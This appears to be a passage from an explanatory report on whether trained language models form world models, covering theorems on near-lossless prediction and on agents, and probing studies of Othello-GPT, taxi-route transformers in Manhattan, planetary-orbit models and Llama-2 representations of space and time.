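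Hash functions can be harder still. If a page lists the hash of a random 128-bit string followed by the string, and the hash is well designed, the best known way to predict the string is to try one candidate after another, which takes about $10^{38}$ attempts on average. A computer making a billion billion attempts per second would need about five trillion years. A network could, however, memorise the hashes of common passwords.

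Computational limits also make the floor harder to estimate. Someone with the key to an encrypted file can predict it as well as the original text, so if the file is long enough that the key's length is negligible, its entropy per character is about the same as the original's. Someone without the key has no feasible way to distinguish the file from random bits, so they couldn't tell whether a model with a loss of 1 bit on every bit of the file had reached the floor or was very far above it.

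For a trained network, the relevant limit is the lowest loss that a network of its size can reach with the computation available to it. This limit is above the entropy floor by an unknown amount. The ideal predictor can factor every numerical product on the internet, but we can't infer that a real network will learn to. The slope argument is less vulnerable to this problem, because a network that can factor six-digit products can still lower its loss by learning to factor seven-digit ones, up to the limit set by its computation.

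### What a near-perfect transformer would need

Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (October 2026) prove a theorem, in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, that gives conditions under which a transformer comes close to perfect prediction. The theorem covers text that comes from a hidden source, much like the hidden Markov models of Shai and colleagues. It bounds the average difference between the true next-token probabilities and the transformer's by the sum of four errors.

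| Source of error | Why it arises | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The transformer sees only the most recent tokens | A longer window, if the source gradually forgets its past |
| Quantization | The theory rounds continuous observations to a finite set of values | Finer rounding; text already consists of discrete tokens |
| Sample complexity | The training data contains too few examples of each window | More data |
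| Architecture and training | The network's parameters and activations have limited precision, and attention blends tokens imperfectly | Finer precision and sharper attention |

The memory error shrinks exponentially with the window's length if the influence of earlier tokens fades quickly enough. If each further token multiplies the error by 0.9, a window of 44 tokens brings it below 1% of its initial value. Detective novels don't meet this condition, since a remark in the first chapter may matter on the last page. For sources with a stable long-run pattern but no such rate of fading, Akman and colleagues prove that the error still vanishes as the window and the other quantities grow, but they don't prove how quickly.

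The sample requirement is harder to meet, because the transformer must see every possible window many times. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of ten, the theorem's formula requires at least 90,000 examples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of three, it requires more than $10^{16}$. Real language models predict well with far less data, which suggests that they exploit regularities across windows that the theorem doesn't cover.

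The transformer in the proof works much like Block's conversation machine. Each of its first layers copies one token from the window to the final position, and a last layer turns the complete window into a prediction. Akman and colleagues describe the target of this construction as a lookup table. Their result therefore clearly shows that very good prediction, under the right conditions, doesn't require a model of the source.

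They also trained their networks differently from language models. They divided the possible parameter values into a grid and used dynamic programming to find the best combination on it, rather than making small adjustments. This makes it possible to prove that the training succeeds, but it is practical only for tiny networks. The main comparison used 98 training examples for each network and took 90 hours. Sources that forgot quickly gave a lower average loss (1.26) than sources that forgot slowly (2.84). However, the lowest loss came from a completely deterministic source, which forgets nothing by the theorem's measure.

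### Agents that don't have to be perfect

Another theorem about world models does not assume near-perfect performance, but it concerns agents that pursue goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with a finite number of states, in which an agent sees the current state and chooses actions. In any given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of these probabilities.

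The researchers give the agent goals with several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and let it choose between alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine itself or find an engineer. If the agent is competent, its choice reveals which alternative it is more likely to achieve. By offering many choices between incompatible goals, the researchers can work out the transition probabilities from the agent's behaviour alone.

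Suppose that, for every goal of up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. If the true probability of some transition is $P$, the researchers can recover an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The next table shows the largest possible error for a transition with a true probability of 0.5.

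| Agent's success, compared with the best possible | Goals of up to 11 steps | 101 steps | 10,001 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.022 |

Even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible one must reveal accurate transition probabilities if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare transitions are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, an agent that succeeds 90% as often as the best possible one on goals of 101 steps might give an estimate that is off by 0.005, five times the true value. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent need not learn every unlikely transition. Similarly, a language model can miss distinctions that seldom affect the next token.

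The theorem has a practical advantage over arguments from the loss, because we can bound how far an agent is from the best possible without knowing how good the best agent is. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so an agent that achieves every goal at least 70% of the time is within 30% of the best possible. For language models, the best possible loss is the entropy floor, which is unknown. But the theorem requires competence on long sequences of goals in a fully visible, unchanging world, which is also hard to establish outside small environments.

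Richens and colleagues also use "world model" in a weaker sense than this report does. They show that somebody who studied the agent's choices could reconstruct the transition probabilities. They don't show that the agent has internal states that correspond to the environment or that it uses such states to choose its actions. The theorem applies to any competent agent, whatever its design, so it would apply to a giant table with an action for every history and goal.

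Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about agents that look only one step ahead, which a next-token predictor might seem to resemble. If such an agent is optimal at goals it has to achieve with its next action, its choices reveal nothing useful about the size of the transition probabilities. For example, if going left reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and going right with probability 0.8, the agent goes left, but it would also go left if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1.

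The theorem about one-step agents does not show that next-token predictors lack world models. It relies on the agent outputting only a choice, which conceals the agent's probabilities. A language model outputs a probability for every possible token, and the log loss penalises it if those probabilities are wrong, so giving the correct token a probability of 0.9 results in a different loss than giving it 0.2. Predicting well one token at a time also requires information about the more distant future, as the Zero-One-Random process showed.

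The main theorem doesn't show that language models have world models either. In its initial training, a language model predicts text and has no goals to achieve over many steps, and text gives only a partial view of the world it describes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and to less general agents than the original theorem required. This is closer to a reader's situation, but the result still assumes that the agent can achieve goals. If developers turn a language model into an agent that reliably completes long tasks, its success at those tasks might satisfy that assumption, but its loss on text would not.

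## Do models trained on board games and city routes learn the board and the map?

Claims about what trained models learn are easier to test on games and maps than on ordinary text, because the rules of a game or the streets of a city determine what can come next. Researchers have trained transformers on lists of moves or turns, without showing them the board or the map, and then looked for a representation of it inside the network.

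### Othello from lists of moves

Two players play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. They take turns placing a disc of their own colour. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Each of the 60 tokens names a square where a player can put a disc, such as F5. The network has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that the tokens stand for squares on a grid. One version was trained on simulated games in which both sides picked legal moves at random, and another on championship games.

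When players choose legal moves at random, the ideal predictor gives every legal move the same probability and every other move zero, so its loss is about 3.3 bits when there are ten legal moves. To find the legal moves, it has to work out the current colour of every disc. This can't be read directly from the list of moves, because a disc that Black placed may have changed colour several times since. Two lists that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, give the same probabilities for all future moves, so they belong to the same causal state.

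The researchers trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but probes with an extra layer did well. They then adjusted the activations until the probe classified a chosen disc as the other colour, and the network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network can't have just recalled games that passed through them. This is evidence for the trained-model claim in this small domain, because the network's internal states matched the board and its predictions depended on them.

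The need for a more powerful probe was a weakness, since such a probe might compute part of the board state itself. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that linear probes could recover the board state if each disc was labeled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction also changed the model's predictions, which was a simpler intervention than the earlier one.

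The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to detect a disc's colour, while the network encodes whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. If one direction in the activations is positive for that player's discs, a positive value means black on Black's turns and white on White's turns. A linear probe for "black" takes the same weighted sum on every turn, so it can't be right on both. The network's encoding suits the game because the rules are the same for both colours, so one set of computations can serve both players.

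### A board computed from many small rules

A person reconstructing a game from a list of moves would play through them one at a time. A transformer with eight layers can't perform as many as sixty updates in sequence before it predicts the next move, so it has to process many moves at once.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found evidence that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. For example, one rule might apply only when a player has just moved to A4, the enemy has a disc on B4 and the player has one on C4, so that B4 changes colour. Other rules would handle the same pattern elsewhere. The researchers also found that the network repeatedly strengthens and weakens its internal representation of the board from layer to layer. They couldn't rule out that the network also uses one compact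 algorithm, but they thought a collection of separate rules was the best explanation. One commenter argued that such a collection may be close to the best that this architecture can do.

The results of the earlier interventions still hold despite this finding. If later layers use the board representation to choose moves, it matters little for the trained-model claim whether a general rule or hundreds of special cases produced that representation. The transformers trained on Mess3 also reached nearly correct beliefs by a method that suited attention rather than by the textbook update. But special cases may generalise less well, because they can fail on positions that training didn't cover, while the rule for trapping discs applies to any position.

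Later work has found the same basic result in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. The models had learned very similar features, so the board representation is unlikely to be an accident of one architecture. The blog post *othello gpt 0* (2025) describes a 6-million-parameter network that learned Othello on a six-by-six board. Its predicted moves were legal 99.97% of the time, and linear probes again suggested that it represents the board.

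*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features. These recovered each disc's colour and its stability, meaning whether an opponent can still flip it. Stability is interesting because a predictor can find the legal moves on the current board without it. Linear probes mainly picked out features that were useful for classification.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

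Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and took the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training text gives the origin, the destination and a list of turns such as N, NW or E, followed by a token that ends the ride. The text doesn't include coordinates or the names of intersections along the way.

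The researchers made three training sets. In the first, which has about 120 million tokens, every ride follows the shortest route. In the second, which has about 1.7 billion, they randomly altered the lengths of the streets before finding the shortest route, to imitate traffic. The third has about 4.7 billion tokens and consists of random walks that end at the stated destination. For each set, they kept the transformer that did best on unseen rides, which had 89 million parameters for the shortest routes and 1.5 billion for the other two.

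All three networks seemed to have learned the city's map. Of the routes they generated between pairs of points not seen together in training, 96% to 99% were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Each network's top-ranked turn was legal in almost 100% of cases. Linear probes on the last layer identified the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time.

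Vafa and colleagues then showed why such scores can mislead. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and a thousand rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A predictor that always gives each column a one-in-seven chance, without using the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of all possible positions because a column is rarely full. A high score for legal moves is therefore strong evidence of a world model only if a predictor without one would score badly.

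### Testing whether the map is coherent

Their stricter tests use a definition of what it means to recover a world. Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of all legal continuations from state $q$, such as all the routes a taxi could take from an intersection to its destination. Let $L^m(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model allows after the text $s$. The model recovers the world if

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

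for every text $s$ that leads to state $q$. This resembles the definition of causal states, except that it asks only which continuations are possible and ignores their probabilities.

A model that gets every next token right would pass, because a continuation is legal exactly when each of its steps is legal. But a model that is almost always right can still fail. If 99.9% of its turns are legal, about one ride in ten will contain an illegal turn within the first 100 steps.

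The compression test uses two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after one route, and the model fails if it gives any turn in them a probability below 1% after the other route. The test is severe because 30 continuations of 60 turns contain 1,800 chances to fail. If each turn had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, the model would fail about 83% of the time.

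The distinction test uses pairs of routes that reach different states. A continuation separates two states if it is valid from one but not the other. Recall is the share of those continuations that the model also treats as separating the states. Precision is the share of continuations the model treats as separating the states that really do.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
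|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Linear probe finds the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks could tell different states apart almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently.

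Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from each network's rides. They asked for rides between 6,400 randomly chosen pairs of points and fed the turns to an algorithm that uses the real streets wherever it can. When a ride makes an illegal turn, the algorithm adds an imaginary street, chosen to fit as many of the following turns as possible. The map for the random-walk network contained streets labelled northwest that run east, and flyovers that cross above other streets. When they put random errors into correct rides at the same rate, they got a map much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random slips.

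The networks completed fewer valid rides when forced to take detours. At each step, with some fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's turn with a different legal turn and let it carry on. For the network trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of the turns with random legal ones cut the share of valid rides from 99% to 69%, and replacing half of them cut it to zero. The random-walk network still completed 74% of its rides when the researchers replaced three quarters of the turns with random legal ones, and 51% when they always substituted the legal turn it ranked lowest.

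Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were far from recovering the street map, but the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the networks' outputs don't fit any coherent map. As the grid-walker networks showed, outputs alone don't establish what happens inside a network. A network with a correct map that sometimes gets its position wrong could produce the same impossible streets as a network with no proper map.

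### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues separated these possibilities by examining the activations of the network trained on random walks, which they call TaxiGPT. For each of about 4,500 intersections, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction in the activations. They then located the taxi by finding which direction best matched the current activations. On new rides, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

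They tested whether the network uses this position by changing it in the activations. They chose two intersections, each one turn away from the same destination but in different directions. When the taxi was at one of them, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. If the network relies on the position, it should then take the turn that leads to the destination from the other intersection. For 94% of the intersections, it did so in more than half of the test scenes, and for 99.3% it did so at least once. In a smaller set of 200 scenes, the edit succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 8% using a random intersection's direction and 0% with no edit.

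A map also shows how streets connect intersections. From an intersection's direction alone, the researchers could recover the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. They also trained probes to predict which intersection a given turn leads to. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the probes were right for 89.2% of legal turns, compared with 0.03% with scrambled labels. The early Othello experiments mostly established that the network represents the current state, while TaxiGPT's activations also carry information about the transitions between states.

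The network keeps track of the taxi by updating a running estimate of its position. When the researchers erased the positions stored at earlier steps of a ride of about thirty turns, their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they erased all but the last six, it was 91.7%. The grid-walker transformers instead worked out their position from all the past moves at once.

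The network also represents the direction to the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They found a plane in the activations where the angle gives the destination's bearing, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, more than 99% of the turns were still legal, but the share of long rides that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. The network therefore uses separate mechanisms to follow the streets and to head for a destination.

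Another direction in the activations controls how much the taxi wanders. TaxiGPT's successful rides were on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest route. Adjusting this direction cut that to 1.26 times, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%. The network had learned enough about Manhattan to drive fairly directly, although it was trained on random walks, which are mostly indirect.

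The trained-model claim looks right for TaxiGPT. The network has internal states that correspond to intersections and streets, and the edits to its position show that it uses them. But it was trained on 4.7 billion tokens about a fixed map with fewer than 10,000 streets, and every legal turn appeared many times in that data.

### How a taxi with a good map gets lost

Beckmann and colleagues still had to explain the impossible streets in the map that Vafa and colleagues drew from TaxiGPT's rides. TaxiGPT reached its destination on 81% of those rides and made an illegal turn on 8.5%. On the rest, it ran out of moves or stopped in the wrong place. In the test that forced detours onto the lowest-ranked legal turn, it made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides and stopped in the wrong place on another 10.7%.

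The explanation has to do with overlap between the directions the network uses to represent intersections, which interpretability researchers call superposition. There are about 4,500 of these directions, and most of their variation fits into 244 of the residual stream's 1,600 dimensions. When the direction for the true intersection is active, directions that overlap with it are partly active too. This is harmless while the true intersection's signal is strong. If that signal weakens and unrelated activity in the same dimensions grows, the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the network then picks turns that would be legal there.

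The signal weakens in situations that were rare in training. The typical distance from origin to destination is 9 moves in the training rides and 32 in the map-drawing test. Only 0.1% of the positions in ordinary rides come after at least 60 turns with at least 20 still to go. In the map-drawing test, such positions made up 5.4% of the total and accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. Forced detours create similar situations, because the legal turn that the network ranks lowest usually leads away from the destination.

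The network tends to store intersections with the same legal turns close together, so most confusions between intersections are harmless. If it mistakes one crossing for another that also allows only north and east, its next turn is still legal, and the earlier positions help it recover. This arrangement, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing, also explains how a network can pass nearly every next-turn test while sometimes placing the taxi at the wrong intersection.

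If interference causes the failures, strengthening the correct signal should prevent them. The researchers added the direction representing the true intersection after every turn. Rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, successful detour rides from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This confirms part of the explanation, because adding the true position couldn't help a network without a map. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, and the network can't supply the true position itself.

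The researchers also looked at why pairs of routes fail the compression test. In all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed, they read the correct shared intersection from the activations after both routes. The failures came from errors during the long continuations, not from confusion about where the continuations started. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a network fails to merge two routes into one state. A high score can mislead too, since a network at the very beginning of training scored 0.40 when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the streets.

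The two studies' measurements are compatible. Vafa and colleagues showed that the network was unreliable in unusual situations, which matters to anyone using it for navigation. Beckmann and colleagues showed that this unreliability didn't come from a missing map. Unreliable behaviour is therefore weaker evidence against the trained-model claim than it first seems.

### Networks that learned only the best routes

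The network trained on random walks has the faithful map. Beckmann and colleagues found much less when they applied the same methods to the networks trained on shortest routes.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
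| Next intersection predicted correctly by probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with the exact set of legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Rides with no illegal turn in the map-drawing test | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |

The main difference between the network trained on shortest routes with traffic and the large random-walk network is what the rides contained. Both have the same design, and the first saw more tokens over its whole training, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, so size doesn't explain the gap.

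Learning the whole map would have done little to reduce these networks' training loss. At a given intersection, the ideal predictor of shortest routes gives zero probability to both a legal turn that leads away from the destination and a turn into a building, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. After a forced detour, the taxi is on a route that can't occur in the training data, so a predictor can output anything there without raising its training loss. Dalla Riva's theorem about predictors that agree on the training distribution and disagree elsewhere describes this situation. In random walks, by contrast, the taxi may take almost any legal turn, so knowing which turns are legal improves prediction at every step.

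The shortest-route networks may therefore have been close to ideal predictors for the data they had, despite their poor results under detours. Those results show that a very good predictor of sensible routes may not contain a map of the city, so the claim about trained models depends heavily on which facts help predict the training text.

These networks still steered in roughly the right direction. Their error was about 25 degrees, compared with about 90 for random directions. So they had learned something about the layout of Manhattan, though much less than a street map shows.

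The shortest-route network also shows that an accurate probe can mislead. A linear probe read the network's position correctly 92.3% of the time, close to what Vafa and colleagues had found. But when Beckmann and colleagues edited the position along the probe's directions, the network's turn changed as expected in only 20.5% of cases. Directions from simple averages read the position correctly only 53.9% of the time, but edits along them worked in 35.5% of cases. The information was present in the activations, but the network seems to have made little use of it in the form the probe found. The network might still store the map in some form that neither method detects.

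Othello networks also differ depending on whether they were trained on random or purposeful play. In tests by Vafa and colleagues, the network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and had a distinction recall of 0.27. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with other legal moves, the championship network completed only 5% of its games legally, compared with 97% for the random-game network. The two networks had looked alike on the standard tests of legal moves and probes. *Emergent World Representations*, by Kenneth Li and colleagues, had already reported sharp differences in which squares influenced each network's predictions.

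Expert players avoid bad moves, so predicting their games depends less on knowing every legal move. But this doesn't fully explain the compression score of zero, because experts should play much the same move from a given board, whatever order the earlier moves came in. There were also far fewer championship games than random ones to learn from.

Human text is more like shortest routes than like random walks, since people write with a purpose and leave out most of what they could have written. But it also covers far more situations than taxi rides do, including mistakes and changes of plan. We can't tell from the taxi experiments which of these matters more.

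### Coherence in large language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models trained on ordinary text, using puzzles about three people in three seats. A list of statements such as "A is in seat 1" and "B is next to C" rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain possible. Two lists that leave the same arrangements possible should therefore allow the same further statements.

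OpenAI's GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements allowed only one arrangement. But when the researchers gave it two lists of statements that left the same possibilities open, it accepted and rejected the same further statements for both only 21% of the time. Solving the puzzles therefore didn't show that GPT-4 tracked the possible arrangements consistently. The test was strict, since a single disagreement in five questions counted as a failure, and it relied on the model's written answers rather than its internal states. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

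### Changing the training objective

Different training data produced different maps, so researchers have also asked whether a different training objective would. Next-token training doesn't require a transformer to summarise the past in one place, because the network can reread earlier tokens. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) wanted transformers to form such a summary.

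Their method, NextLat, adds a second training task, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token. They prove that if this prediction is perfect and the next-token probabilities are correct, each internal state contains all the information from the earlier text that matters for predicting the rest. This follows because each internal state gives the probabilities for the next token, the state and that token together give the next internal state, and so on to the end of the text.

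The researchers trained transformers on the random-walk taxi rides with four objectives: ordinary next-token prediction, two that make the network predict several future tokens, and NextLat. In the detour test, they replaced three quarters of the turns with random legal ones.

| Training objective | Top-ranked turn is legal | Compression | Valid rides with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0.65 | 85% |
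| Several future tokens, separately | 100% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several future tokens, jointly | 100% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next token and next internal state | 100% | 0.71 | 95% |

All four networks had a perfect score for the next turn, but their compression scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.71. The perfect score means only that the top-ranked turn was always legal. The probabilities could still be wrong, so the networks may differ in excess loss. Predicting several tokens separately improved the handling of detours by ten points without changing compression, which again suggests that no single number measures how good a map is.

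Ordinary next-token training did better here than in the original study, where the random-walk network completed 74% of its rides under the same kind of detours. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance hadn't settled after one pass. Some of the incoherence in the 2024 study may have come from stopping training early, although the networks also differed in size.

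Beckmann and colleagues looked inside two of these networks and found that NextLat had improved the representation of streets. Their probes predicted the next intersection correctly 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.9% after ordinary training. The NextLat network also lost track of its position less often, at 0.24% of steps instead of 0.56%. But ordinary next-token training had already produced most of the map, and the share of successful rides when detours forced the lowest-ranked turn rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

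On the shortest-route data, changing the training objective helped even less. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict up to eight tokens ahead while keeping its forecasts close to its later internal states. The compression score rose from 0.108 to 0.143 and the share of rides completed despite occasional detours rose from 69% to 73%, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. They also found that when two streets lead to the same place two steps later, training on that later step can raise the probability of a shortcut that doesn't exist. In their small test graphs, that probability rose about fivefold but stayed around one in ten thousand.

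Vafa and colleagues' network trained on random walks had a compression score of 0.50, and their network trained on shortest routes had a score of 0.10. The two networks also differed in size, but this gap is much larger than any improvement from a new objective on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues likewise consider the data the most important factor.

They also tracked a smaller random-walk network through 300,000 training steps. After 3,000 steps, they could recover the exact legal turns for 98% of intersections, and the compass had nearly reached its peak accuracy. But they could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections, and this share didn't reach 95% until step 30,000. This fits the account in which a network first learns whatever lowers the loss most. Legal turns matter for every prediction, while confusing two intersections with the same legal turns raises the loss only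 a little at first.

### Planets and Newton's law

The taxi study tested whether a model had learned the city map, and a model needs most of that map to predict random walks well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three co-authors studied a case where a model can predict well without learning the underlying explanation. They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets and asked whether it had learned Newton's mechanics.

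Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and gave rules for how a planet's speed changes along them. Isaac Newton later explained these patterns by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. Both accounts predict a single planet's path well, but only Newton's also covers moons, tides and falling apples.

The researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe, in which they give a trained network a small amount of data on a new task and look at how it extrapolates. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should easily learn tasks that depend on forces, and its guesses should follow Newton's law. The network predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but its guesses about forces didn't follow the law. The researchers tried to recover the law behind those guesses with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula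 that fits a set of numbers, and got a nonsensical one.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that gravitational forces did not appear in the network's internal representations even with 20 billion training tokens, and that the reason remained unclear.

This may be partly because the objective doesn't require the network to compute forces. To predict a planet's path, the network has to infer the shape of the orbit and the planet's current place on it. The acceleration follows from these by a short calculation, but the network never has to do it. A network that learned Kepler's patterns, or some less elegant approximation to them, could have the same loss as one that learned Newton's law. In Dalla Riva's terms, nothing in the training data separates the two.

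The orbit study counts against a strong reading of Sutskever's claim that accurate prediction leads a network to the underlying reality. It counts less against the claim that trained networks model the causes that affect their predictions. The test measures how a network behaves after further training on a new task, so it doesn't show how the network originally predicted orbits. TaxiGPT also shows that a network can do badly on tests of its behavior and still have a good internal representation. Vafa and his co-authors found that sequence models tend to group together states with the same allowed next moves, and took this as a sign of a shallow model. But Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in a network that also had an accurate map, and there the grouping made mistakes less harmful.

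The result still matters to anyone who wants to use such a network for science. Among the networks Vafa and his co-authors tested, those that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better after further training on new tasks that depend on the same world model.

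## Do models trained on ordinary text represent the world it describes?

Researchers could check the Othello and taxi networks against a known board and a known map. Ordinary text has no such reference, so they choose facts they can verify separately, such as where a city is or when a film came out. They test whether a model's activations encode those facts and whether its predictions depend on them.

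### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models. They fed in the names of about 40,000 places, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and also trained probes to predict the dates of historical figures' deaths, of songs, films and books, and of news headlines.

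For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes had an R² of 0.91 on unseen names from around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York. Scores for dates ranged from 0.75 to 0.89. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and more powerful probes improved the scores only slightly.

But the probe might have supplied the geography itself. If the network records only which country a place is in, a probe can learn a typical latitude for each country and still score well. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. Leaving out countries raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to place the omitted countries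 in the right direction from the others, but not in the right spot. Leaving out whole boroughs of New York raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not much better than chance.

A name can also give away a location by its spelling, since "-ville" and "-grad" are common in different parts of the world. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this by predicting the coordinates from short sequences of letters in the names, without using a language model. This gave an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. Garg treats such a score as a floor and calculates how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the probe covers:

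$$\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

On world places, the probe on the largest model scored 0.91, and the floor, set by a predictor that uses only spelling, is 0.61. The probe therefore closed (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 77%, of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. For New York, the floor is 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 on the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 on the largest. The New York scores could therefore come from a map of the city or just from the borough names and street numbers in the data. The world scores are still evidence of a map, although a better predictor from spelling would raise the floor.

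Garg applied the same test to probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers also classified 97% of statements about Spanish-English translations correctly, while a classifier that saw only the wording scored 49%, no better than chance. The two kinds of statement share almost no wording, so the activations must contain something else that distinguishes true from false. But when probes trained on statements about cities were tested on the same statements with "not" added, they scored only 75% on a 13-billion-parameter model and 37% on a 70-billion-parameter one, where guessing would give 50%.

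More recent models still seem to be more accurate about geography at large scales than at small ones. *GPSBench*, a 2026 test of models' skill with GPS coordinates, found that they did well at the level of countries, but that every model's accuracy for cities was below 25%. Adding random errors of up to a kilometre to the coordinates made little difference, so *GPSBench* attributes the results to general geographic knowledge rather than memorised strings of digits. We would expect this pattern if training favours the most useful distinctions, because the text around a town's name depends on the language, currency and politics of its country but rarely on the town's exact longitude.

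### Whether predictions depend on the map

To test whether the Llama-2 models use the locations and dates that the probes found, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They gave the smallest Llama-2 model prompts saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19", and setting one such neuron to different values changed the predicted decade for all three. When they set another neuron to zero, the loss rose sharply on some text about places, such as the word "Europe" in a passage calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. They listed only the ten contexts where the loss rose most, so the typical effect could be much smaller.

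*Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) identified attention heads in several models that handle facts that change over time, such as who held an office in a given year. Disabling these heads made the models worse at recalling such facts but left their knowledge of unchanging facts intact. The heads responded to years whether they were written as numbers or described in words. Adjusting the heads' output changed the models' answers.

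Other causal tests are harder to interpret. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly, but a probe could do this by detecting the word "above" in the sentence. The researchers also added the direction for a relation to the model's activations and checked whether the output contained the matching word. They conclude that the model uses a spatial representation, but an edit that only made the word "above" more likely would pass the same test.

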